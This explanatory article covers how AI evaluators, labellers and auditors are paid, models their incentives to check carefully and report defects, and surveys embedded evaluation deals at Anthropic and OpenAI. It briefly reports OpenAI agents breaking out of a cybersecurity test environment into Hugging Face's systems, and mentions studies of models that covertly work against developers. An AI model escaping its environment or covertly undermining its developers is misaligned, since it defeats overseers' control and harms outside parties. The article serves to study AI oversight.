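# How AI Evaluators, Data Labellers and Auditors Are Paid, and What They Lose When They Are Wrong

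## Who checks AI systems for pay, and who bears the harm

Developers, the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models, pay three kinds of outsiders. Data labellers write, rank or grade the examples that developers use to train and test models. Evaluators test a model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. Auditors check whether a developer's practices and claims meet a stated standard, law or policy. When these outsiders get something wrong, they usually lose much less than the people who relied on their work.

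The problem is older than AI. Accountants audit the companies that hire them, rating agencies grade bonds for the firms that issue them, and economists have terms for what goes wrong in such arrangements. Here, "checker" means anyone paid to examine another party's product, in AI or elsewhere.

### Labelling, evaluation and audit

A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text, then on human judgements. Workers write good answers to questions, or read two answers and mark the better one. Firms called vendors recruit most of these workers and deliver the finished batches of data, which the developer uses for training or as the answer key for a test. Labelling therefore starts before there is a finished model to examine, though developers keep buying labels as they update their models.

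Evaluators produce findings, such as a score on a set of tasks, a record of successful attacks on a model's safeguards, or a judgement about whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Much of this work happens shortly before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field as of December 2025 and found that test windows rarely exceeded a few weeks and often shrank to days. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, sorts the work by purpose. In confirmation, the evaluator repeats or reviews the developer's own tests. In robustness work, it uses its own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. In supplementation, it lends the developer expertise or extra staff for internal testing, and mostly doesn't judge anyone's claims.

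An auditor delivers a conclusion about an organisation as well as its products. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) says that an outside auditor must have formal access to the system and that the audit must end in a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, that other people can act on. The timing of audits varies more than that of evaluation or data labelling. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) discusses private bodies that would assess AI systems under a government licence, and notes that they could check a model before release, a product that uses the model, a deployment in a particular setting, or the system once people are using it.

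According to Brundage and colleagues, nobody was yet doing the kind of full audit they propose for leading developers at the end of 2025. The closest example they found was METR's review of a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's methods and evidence. It also read an unredacted version of a safety document so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues place this review at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

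Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research who posts under that name on the forum LessWrong, thinks people conflate two activities here, generating facts and analysing evidence. An evaluator who runs a hacking test generates a fact, while an auditor mostly analyses facts, many of which come from the company itself. Outsiders can sometimes repeat a hacking test, but they have to trust an auditor's conclusion when it rests on documents they are not allowed to see.

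### Three contracts from payment to harm

Suppose a developer wants 50,000 rankings of answers to medical questions. It picks a vendor and pays by the batch, and the vendor picks and pays the workers. The developer's training team then uses the rankings. If half the workers click at random, the developer gets a worse model, receives complaints, has to retrain it and loses customers. People who follow the model's bad medical advice are harmed too, later and perhaps more seriously. The workers who clicked at random may lose their jobs if the vendor catches them, but otherwise they lose nothing.

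A developer with a nearly finished model that might be useful to hackers decides for itself whether to bring in an outside evaluator. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) interprets OpenAI's safety framework as recognising outside evaluation only where the company itself judged that a deployment warranted it. If the developer goes ahead, it negotiates a private contract covering scope, access and what the evaluator may publish. The developer does not always pay the evaluator, because philanthropy funds part of the field. But access to an unreleased model is valuable to an evaluator, and only the developer can grant it.

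An evaluator's finding goes to the managers who decide whether to release the model. It may then appear in the system card, the public document that accompanies a new model, sometimes without the evaluator's name. Corporate customers and officials rely on that document. If the evaluator missed something and an attacker uses the model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital may bear the loss even if it never bought anything from the developer. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the leading developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret it.

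Audits of online platforms are a well-described example. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for regular independent audits. The platform chooses the audit firm, which may hire subcontractors who understand, say, recommendation algorithms or the spread of illegal content. Regulators and the public use the result. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) identifies subcontracting as a weak point, because information about a subcontractor and the reasons for choosing it passes through the lead auditor, and a subcontractor who wants the next job has a motive to be more positive than the evidence warrants. If the audit is wrong, the users whom the algorithm steers towards dangerous or illegal material bear the harm.

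### What the buyer wants

A developer that buys labels is the first to be harmed if they are inaccurate, because they make its own product worse. It therefore usually wants accurate labels, but the seller may find careful work tedious.

A developer that pays for an audit may prefer a pass. A pass helps it sell to governments and regulated industries, reassures investors and might serve as evidence in court, while a fail can delay a launch. The developer and the auditor can therefore both benefit from a lax audit, and the people with the strongest interest in a strict one are not party to the contract. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warned of this early, citing audits of companies' environmental and social records, where conflicts of interest had already caused problems.

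The contrast has limits. Developers have reasons to want the truth from an auditor, since an early warning does them less harm than a public accident. A buyer of labels may care more about price and speed than accuracy, or may welcome generous grading if it plans to advertise the scores. In evaluation, the buyer's wishes can change within a single engagement. A developer that asks an evaluator to attack its safeguards so that it can repair them wants the attacks to succeed, but it has some reason to hope for fewer findings once they are due to appear in a system card. What a buyer wants probably depends more on who will read the result than on whether it is paying for labels, an evaluation or an audit.

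### Terms from economics

*Moral hazard* means taking less care because someone else bears the loss and the lack of care is hard to see. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to labellers, who can turn in poor work without bearing its full consequences. For example, a worker paid per task might rank answers without reading them.

*Hidden effort* is the care a worker takes that the buyer cannot observe. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), the company offers a payment scheme and the labeller then chooses how hard to work. The company cannot see that choice, so it can only inspect a sample of the output and tie pay to what it finds. Buyers have the same problem with evaluators, because a report that a model resisted every attack may read the same whether the evaluator spent forty hours trying or four hundred.

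An *externality* is a cost that falls on someone outside a deal. For example, a developer and an evaluator might both save money by cutting a week of testing, while a stranger loses her savings to a fraud that the model helped to write.

*Adverse selection* arises when buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad ones before they buy, so good sellers struggle to recover the cost of higher quality. Brundage and colleagues see this danger among AI developers, because responsible developers spend more on safety while less cautious ones can make similar claims and spend less. Unlike moral hazard, which concerns how people behave once they have a contract, adverse selection concerns who gets the contract.

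*Independence* is the hardest of these terms to define. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) requires that evaluators can decide which methods to use and what the results mean, and can report their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and funds. Evaluators must also be able in practice to run and repeat the tests, and need institutions that can keep the work going. The paper opens with a joint test of AI agents in 2025. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, and its staff are among the report's authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models. The record does not show whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone.

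### In-house, contracted and independent

*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) defines three kinds of audit. A first-party audit takes place inside the organisation that built the system. A second-party audit comes from a contractor, a category that includes the "big four" accounting and consulting firms. A third-party audit comes from an organisation with no contractual relationship to the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026) and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, divide evaluation along the same lines. By these definitions, an evaluator who tests an unreleased model under a contract with its developer is a second party.

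Much of the field nevertheless calls such evaluators third parties. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term even for outsiders who add capacity to a developer's internal testing. Its description of open-ended assessment also includes internal staff who are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests.

"Third party" is used loosely partly because financial auditing commonly applies it to any separate organisation, including an accounting firm paid by the client it audits. Brundage and colleagues use the term in this way. It also sounds better in a press release than "contractor". In addition, the strict definition would exclude nearly everyone with close access to AI systems. A researcher with no contract generally sees only what an ordinary customer sees, and anyone who wants to examine an unreleased model or internal records has to sign an agreement.

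Neither usage determines how free a checker is. Researchers with no contract still need an account with the developer, and Bommasani and colleagues describe terms of service that often forbid safety research and expose researchers to bans or legal action. Buck reports that Redwood, which has reviewed developers' safety work, does not depend much on official relationships with them and would survive losing those relationships. The label is less informative than the details Bommasani and colleagues want made public: whether the developer pays the outside tester, whether the tester faces limits on what it can disclose, and how much time and access it had.

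### Three ways to miss a fault

Suppose a developer releases a model that, over a long conversation, gives real help with a dangerous pathogen. An evaluator had tested the model and reported no serious concern. Outsiders cannot tell which of three things happened.

The evaluator may not have looked hard enough, which would be a simple case of hidden effort. It asked a standard set of single questions, recorded the refusals and stopped, although it had another week and the means to continue.

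An evaluator may find a fault and keep quiet, or describe it so mildly that no reader notices. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may be tempted to soften critical conclusions because they need good relations with a developer to get access to its next model. They do not document a case in which an AI evaluator gave way to this pressure. A reader replying to Buck compared the evaluators' position with that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that, in the reader's account, stayed silent about fraud at the energy company Enron because it could not afford to lose the client.

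An evaluator may also have been unable to find the fault. It may have lacked a biologist, or the developer may have let it send questions to the model but not see the model's intermediate reasoning, capped the number of questions, or changed the model halfway through. Brundage and colleagues report obstacles of this sort and estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on safety evaluation of the most advanced models. Public bodies face similar obstacles. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's state auditor struggled to examine an unemployment insurance system because the agency, which depended on an outside software firm for the data, did not supply it completely or on time.

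Incentives explain the first two failures but only partly explain the lack of skill or access. A developer that prefers a pass can limit the evaluator's access, and an evaluator on a small fee will not hire the biologist. Better terms could change both decisions. Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator report "insufficient evidence" as a proper result, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding information. But marking developers down for secrecy can make the grades less credible. Buck recalls that AI Lab Watch, a project that graded developers, at first scored Google poorly on security because it disclosed little, and some staff at Google DeepMind then trusted the grades less.

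The rest of this failure comes from the limits of current testing science. Testing can show that a model is at least as dangerous as the worst behaviour testers have drawn out of it, but it cannot rule out something worse. A higher fee will not give evaluators a test that nobody has invented yet, and a penalty for missing the pathogen fault would fall as heavily on an evaluator who had tried everything it knew as on a careless one.

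## When careful checking pays: a model of the evaluator's choice

An evaluator with the skill and access to find a fault still has to decide whether the search is worth the money. A short model shows how a competent evaluator can make a decision that is sensible for itself but bad for everyone else.

Suppose a developer hires an evaluator to test a model before release. Let q be the chance that the model has a serious defect. The evaluator can work quickly or carefully. Careful work raises the chance of finding a defect by Δ and costs an extra c. If the evaluator misses a defect, the harm is H. The evaluator expects to bear only part of that loss, D, for instance in damages or forfeited pay. If it reports a defect, it loses future business worth B, because the developer takes its next contract elsewhere.

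Careful work makes a difference only when the model has a defect that a quick job would have missed and a careful one catches. The chance of that is q times Δ, so care is worth its cost to society if

qΔH ≥ c.

In the same event the evaluator escapes D, but it now has bad news to deliver, which costs it B. Care therefore pays for the evaluator only if

qΔ(D − B) ≥ c.

An evaluator that has found a defect can also keep quiet about it. It loses B if it reports the defect and an average of D if it doesn't, so it reports only if D ≥ B. An evaluator that wouldn't report a defect has no reason to look for one.

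The numbers in this example are invented. One model in twenty has a serious defect (q = 5%). A quick check finds 20% of these defects and a careful one finds 80%, so Δ is 0.6. Careful work costs an extra $200,000, a missed defect does $100m of harm, and an adverse report costs the evaluator $1m of business. Careful work prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × $100m = $3m of harm per job, fifteen times its extra cost. But it pays for the evaluator only if 0.03 × (D − $1m) is at least $200,000, so D must be at least about $7.67m.

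If D is between $1m and $7.67m, the evaluator reports whatever it finds but doesn't look hard. Because it reports honestly, its clients and the public could easily assume, wrongly, that it also checks carefully.

The calculation assumes that the evaluator is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a 1% chance of losing $1m the same as a certain loss of $10,000. It also leaves out anything else the evaluator could lose, such as its reputation or its staff's pride in their work.

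### Three arrangements that fail

| Arrangement | D | Evaluator's expected gain from care, before its cost of $200,000 | Does it look carefully? | Does it report what it finds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | $0 | None | No | No |
| Liability, with assets of $2m | $2m | $30,000 | No | Yes |
| 5% share of the harm | $5m | $120,000 | No | Yes |
| Break-even point | $7.67m | $200,000 | Just | Yes |

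A fixed fee, however large, gives the evaluator no incentive to check carefully, because the evaluator earns the same for quick work as for careful work.

Liability fails because the evaluator is small. A court might order it to pay $100m, but it can lose only the $2m it has.

A 5% share of the harm, the same fraction that American rules make many lenders keep when they sell loans as securities, comes closer but is still too small. The evaluator would need a share of nearly 8%. Even 5% of this harm is more than the evaluator owns, so someone would have to set the money aside beforehand.

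### Re-checking the work

Suppose the developer no longer chooses its evaluator, so the evaluator loses no business by reporting adversely and B is zero. That alone lowers the break-even point only to $6.67m, and a 5% share is still too small to reach it.

Now suppose a second team re-checks 20% of jobs, and the evaluator pays a $1m penalty whenever the team finds that it skipped the careful work. Skipping saves the evaluator $200,000 but costs it an average of 0.2 × $1m = $200,000 in penalties. The two amounts are equal, so any larger penalty would make careful work the better choice. With B at zero, the evaluator also loses nothing by reporting what it finds. Researchers have tried a similar combination on auditors of industrial pollution.

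A $1m penalty works where a $5m stake fails because an evaluator that skips careful work is much more likely to have to pay the penalty. Skipping careful work leads to an avoidable miss in only 3% of jobs, so each dollar at stake in the harm adds three cents to the expected cost of skipping it. Each dollar of penalty adds twenty cents, because the re-checkers can catch skipped work whether or not the model had a defect. Neither q nor H affects the result, so the same penalty should work for both rare disasters and common nuisances. This evaluator can also afford to pay it.

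Both halves of the reform matter. If the developer still chose the evaluator, the evaluator would run the tests to avoid the penalty and then hide the results to keep the client. Deterring this would take a penalty of at least $5m for hiding a finding, and re-checks at the same rate would have to expose hidden findings too.

The weakest assumption is probably that a re-check always exposes skipped work. If it does so only half the time, the expected penalty falls to $100,000, and either the second team has to re-check 40% of jobs or the penalty has to rise to $2m, which is everything the evaluator owns. If re-checks expose skipped work a quarter of the time, no penalty the evaluator can pay is large enough at a 20% re-check rate. Evaluators of AI models may well face detection rates this low, because a second team can tell that a standard test never ran but will struggle to tell whether somebody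 spent a week trying to think of new attacks.

### Hidden effort

The term qΔ stands for the effect of hidden effort, a problem that *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) set out in general form. In one example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down. To motivate him, the owner has to tie his pay to the running time. That exposes the repairman to bad luck, which he dislikes, so the owner can't make the incentive very strong. In Holmström's numerical case, the best such contract gets half the effort the owner would get if he could watch the repairman work.

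The owner does better if he can find out which part broke. If the repairman had no control over that part, the breakdown is weak evidence of how hard he worked, and the owner can take that into account when paying him. Holmström proves that any signal that adds information about effort, however noisy, can make both sides better off if it costs nothing to collect and use. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists regard this as the most robust result in the literature on moral hazard. For evaluators, such signals could include test logs, records of hours and repeat runs by another team.

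Holmström adds in a footnote that if a check is precise and penalties can be high, even a very small chance of a check is enough. In the example above, re-checking 1% of jobs with a $20m penalty would produce the same expected loss as re-checking 20% with a $1m penalty, but an evaluator who has $2m couldn't pay the larger penalty.

His paper assumes a risk-averse agent because moral hazard can be avoided with a risk-neutral one, and Harris and Raviv (1979) find no gain from monitoring a risk-neutral agent. Such an agent needs no supervision if it can take on the whole result. Monitoring still changes the behaviour of the risk-neutral evaluator in the example because it has only $2m and can't bear all $100m of the harm. If it could, it would gain almost $3m from care that costs $200,000, and nobody would have to re-check its work.

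### Rewarding only what someone can measure

Re-checks can also misdirect effort. Suppose that half of the $200,000 pays for a standard set of tests, which leaves logs, and the other half pays for an open-ended search for new attacks, which leaves little trace. The tests raise the probability of detection by 0.2 and the search raises it by 0.4. If the second team can check only the logs, the evaluator runs the tests, since skipping them would save $100,000 but cost $200,000 in expected penalties. It skips the search, which saves $100,000 but exposes the public to an extra $2m of expected harm.

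If both tasks need the same few experts, a larger penalty for missing logs may even reduce the time they spend searching. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) builds its theory around this kind of competition between tasks. The theory can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers who respond strongly to incentive pay. A strong reward for the measured task would draw too much effort away from the unmeasured one. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) described moving from models that focused narrowly on pay for performance to models in which employees have several tasks and firms use many instruments other than money.

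This partly restores the case for a fixed fee. In the arithmetic above, an evaluator on a fixed fee takes no care, but only because that evaluator is interested in nothing except money. Staff who take some pride in finding faults might divide their time more sensibly under a fixed fee than under a penalty that applies to half of their job.

### Too few assets to punish

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains the $2m ceiling. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 the same as one that would make him liable for $30,000, because he loses everything either way. He may therefore take too little care, and may also take up a risky activity he would avoid if he had to pay for all the harm. For the same reason, an evaluator might accept work it lacks the expertise to do properly.

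The problem is milder when injurers are liable only for negligence. Careful work then removes their liability altogether, whereas under strict liability it only lowers their chance of having to pay. In the example, a careful evaluator still misses a defect in 1% of jobs and a quick one in 4%, so care reduces the chance of having to pay by three percentage points under strict liability and by four under negligence. The break-even point therefore falls from $7.67m to $5.75m under negligence. That is still far more than the evaluator has, and the lower figure assumes that a court can tell careful work from quick work. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) revisits the comparison and separates care that costs money from care that takes only effort. The distinction matters for an evaluator because money it spends on testing is no longer there for a court to take.

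Insurance is a limited remedy because people with few assets have little reason to buy it. Shavell points out that, in his example, 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses the buyer would never have borne. For the evaluator with $2m, the share would be 98%.

If the law makes the evaluator buy $100m of cover, its incentive to take care depends on whether the insurer can tell careful work from quick work. Under strict liability, a fair premium is $1m per job for careful work and $4m for quick work. If the insurer can tell them apart, the evaluator saves $3m in premium by spending $200,000 on care. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium for both, and the evaluator, with nothing left at stake, takes no care. Full cover also weakens the evaluator's motive to report defects, because the insurer pays if a hidden one does harm. The policy would have to exclude losses from defects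 that the evaluator knew about and concealed.

Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that these remedies can keep out people with few assets whose work would have been worthwhile. Requiring evaluators to own $7.67m in assets would make the threat of liability real for those that remained, but it could exclude a small non-profit with the best biologists.

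If a payer can't take enough away from an evaluator, it can offer the evaluator a reward that it stands to lose. *Limited Liability and Incentive Contracting with Ex-ante Action Choices* (Innes, 1990) studies an entrepreneur who raises money from an investor and then decides how hard to work. The investor can't take more than the firm has, so the best contract puts as much of the entrepreneur's reward as possible into good outcomes, which hard work makes more likely. If the investor's payment can't fall when profits rise, that contract is ordinary debt, in which the entrepreneur repays a fixed sum and keeps the rest.

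An evaluator's client could apply the same logic by promising a bonus of $5.67m if no missed defect is discovered. Added to the evaluator's own $2m, this brings D to the break-even point. But careful evaluators miss a defect in only 1% of jobs, so the client would pay about $5.6m on average for $200,000 of extra work. Economists call the excess a rent, and few clients would agree to pay it. A bonus tied to re-checks is far cheaper. If B is zero and the evaluator receives $1m each time a re-check confirms careful work, the client pays $200,000 on average, which equals the cost of the extra work, and the evaluator needs no assets of its own.

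### Buying silence

The condition D ≥ B comes from a different branch of theory. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) models an organisation with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence about the worker that the owner wants, and the worker can pay the supervisor to hide it. To prevent this, the owner must make disclosure worth at least as much to the supervisor as the worker would pay for silence.

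For the evaluator, B has the same effect as the bribe, although nobody has to offer one. Tirole's remedy is also harder to apply, because the public is in the owner's position, and it usually has no contract with the evaluator and can't raise the evaluator's reward for disclosure.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes money to stop looking. In their model, the owner can ignore this danger when supervision is cheap and likely to find something. Careful testing of an AI model is expensive and often inconclusive, so anyone designing a scheme for evaluators should probably worry that they will be paid not to look, as well as paid to hide what they find.

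### Reputation

Reputation is the main reason to think the example is too gloomy. Many contracts hold without a court because the parties want to deal with each other again. Holmström himself says that firms keep unwritten promises to employees because they worry about their reputation in the labour market.

Reputation adds to D. Suppose an evaluator's future profits are worth $10m today and one public failure would end them. If harm follows quickly and everyone knows who tested the AI model, D is $10m, well above the break-even point, and the evaluator works carefully even without a penalty, re-check or lawsuit.

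This incentive weakens quickly when harm takes years to appear or the public may not trace it to the evaluator. If the public traces only half of all failures to the evaluator, D falls to $5m. If the harm also takes ten years to appear, and the evaluator discounts future losses at 10% a year, D falls to $1.9m. If the public traces only a quarter of failures after the same delay, D falls just below $1m, and the evaluator is better off hiding what it finds.

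Blame for AI failures is often hard to assign. The developer may have changed the model after the test, several evaluators may have worked on it, and the system card may not name them. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) argues that economists should distinguish injurers whom nobody identifies from injurers who can't pay, since earlier work used the two terms interchangeably. An evaluator can be both. If courts identify the responsible evaluator half the time and it has $2m to lose, its expected liability is only $1m.

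The problem is even worse for rare harms. If a defect occurs in one model in a thousand and does $10bn of damage, careful work is worth $6m per job to society, more than in the original example. But for careful work to be worthwhile for the evaluator, D would have to reach about $334m, which is probably more than any evaluator's reputation is worth.

The rarity of defects also makes a good reputation less informative. With the original numbers, even if every missed defect became public, a careful evaluator would have a 90% chance of completing ten jobs without a known failure, compared with 66% for a careless one, so a buyer would learn very little from comparing two clean records.

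An evaluator also has more than one reputation. Governments, insurers and investors may value strictness, while a developer in a hurry may value an evaluator that doesn't cause trouble. B measures what the evaluator loses when it disappoints the developer. If insurers and governments refused to accept reports from lenient evaluators, developers would have a reason to hire strict ones, and B would shrink. But insurers and governments would need to be able to tell strict evaluators from lenient ones, and they can't do that from a record of ten clean jobs.

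## How AI evaluators and auditors are paid and chosen now

In late 2026 the leading developers still chose their own outside evaluators, but not all of those evaluators took a fee. Anthropic paid a consulting firm, while donors funded METR, the non-profit that had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. OpenAI signed four organisations in November, including a start-up it had earlier explored buying. In the example above, an evaluator that reports a defect loses future business worth B. B can be large even for an evaluator that takes no fee, because a developer can also withhold access, time, information or permission to publish.

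### Anthropic and Accenture

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators, known in the field as embedded evaluators, work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Six days later Anthropic named the first one, the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate models, attack them to expose flaws, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1bn in building capacity over five years, a figure that is not Accenture's fee.

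The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation because the work is urgent, but that the company thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that neither source exists yet. Anthropic also concedes that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

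The two companies already did a lot of business together. In December 2025 they formed a joint business group to help large firms adopt Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that neither company's press release on the evaluation deal mentioned a potential conflict of interest.

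Accenture is much bigger than the evaluator in the earlier example, which had only $2m to lose. It can afford a penalty, and it has a reputation to protect with clients outside AI testing. But its B is bigger too. If a harsh report annoyed Anthropic, Accenture could lose the evaluation work and some of its standing as a partner. Even if Anthropic took the report well, the bad news would make Claude harder to sell, and Accenture has built a consulting practice on selling it.

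Accenture also has reasons to be strict. If Claude misbehaved in its clients' systems, they would suffer and might blame Accenture for recommending it. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* also quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture will do similar work for other developers, so losing one evaluation client would hurt it less. But those developers will see how Accenture treats its first client before they hire it.

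### METR inside Anthropic

METR got better terms than Accenture and takes no fee. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says that Anthropic withholds the architecture details because evaluators may also work for its competitors and it fears leaks. For the same reason, METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing.

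METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a removal was unjustified, it may say so publicly without revealing what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

These terms came out of a negotiation. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had published its own proposal, which asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose any limits on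 access.

Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval but receive less information. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk report, is in the bottom tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review. This gives SecureBio something to lose if its review is harsh, even if nobody at Anthropic intends the expanded rights as a reward for a mild one.

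Anthropic says a good evaluator needs expertise, access, freedom to publish and independence. Clubic summarises independence as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it for money or operations. METR fits this description better than Accenture. Anthropic also compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. It admits that the comparison is imperfect, and one difference is that banks do not choose their examiners.

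METR's position has improved a great deal since its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, which it did under non-disclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. METR asked people not to describe that work as an audit.

### What redactions do to a finding

In November 2026 METR published a report on how quickly Anthropic's research was speeding up. After analysing about eleven weeks of internal data and interviewing employees, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

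Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would add to the risks METR was worried about. He also said this project began well before the embedded evaluation and was separate from it.

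McCandlish's argument is reasonable. Redaction terms are hard to negotiate because the facts a competitor would most like to have are often the ones a reader needs to judge the finding. A developer can therefore redact in good faith and still leave the public to take the conclusion on trust.

However, the report was an imperfect test of whether Anthropic tolerates bad news. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may like faster progress even though it alarms people who worry about safety.

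METR tried a partial remedy in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer have to trust the four companies as well.

### Who pays METR

METR relies on donations, and reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71m in six months. It does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but they let it use their models without charging it for all the computing power. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this benefit and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

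Donations change the evaluator's incentives in two ways. A donor who cares about safety may stop giving to a lenient evaluator, which discourages leniency. But donors also value METR's access, since few other organisations can report on what happens inside a leading developer. If Anthropic or OpenAI shut METR out, METR might struggle to raise as much money. METR's B therefore probably includes some of its donations, although no developer pays them.

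David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The writer Kevin Bass alleged in September 2026 that the Anthropic shares of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help to fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, two grant-makers that support METR. Protos reported the allegation in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* but said it had not checked it. Moskovitz has said that his Anthropic shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and the head of Coefficient Giving has said that the shares did not go to his organisation.

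Even if Bass has traced the money correctly, the link is weak evidence that METR goes easy on Anthropic. METR would gain from a rise in Anthropic's value only if a richer foundation then gave it more. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reports $10.1bn in assets, more than a hundred times what METR raised from all its donors in those six months, so it could keep funding METR whatever happened to Anthropic. The allegation is a better argument for publishing the names and holdings of an evaluator's main donors, so that readers can judge the link for themselves.

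### METR's unpaid inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. METR took no fee, in keeping with its policy.

OpenAI first gave the three researchers two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described in their report as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

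These researchers received no fee that might have made them lenient, and they were frank about the weaknesses of their own work. The inquiry was short of people and time, because OpenAI decided how long they could stay and an unpaid non-profit can assign only a limited number of staff to another organization's accident. A fee might have paid for a larger team, but unless the money came from elsewhere, it would also have made the investigators dependent on the company they were investigating.

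### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Amodei's pledge in September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements for a first round of embedded assessments. The terms in the table come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
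| METR | Look for unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | One training run; narrower than METR's own proposal, as OpenAI acknowledges |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Examine the inner workings of models to monitor training and fix faults | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

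Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

OpenAI also selects which employees Apollo may interview. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Otherwise, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. At Anthropic, by contrast, employees may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks.

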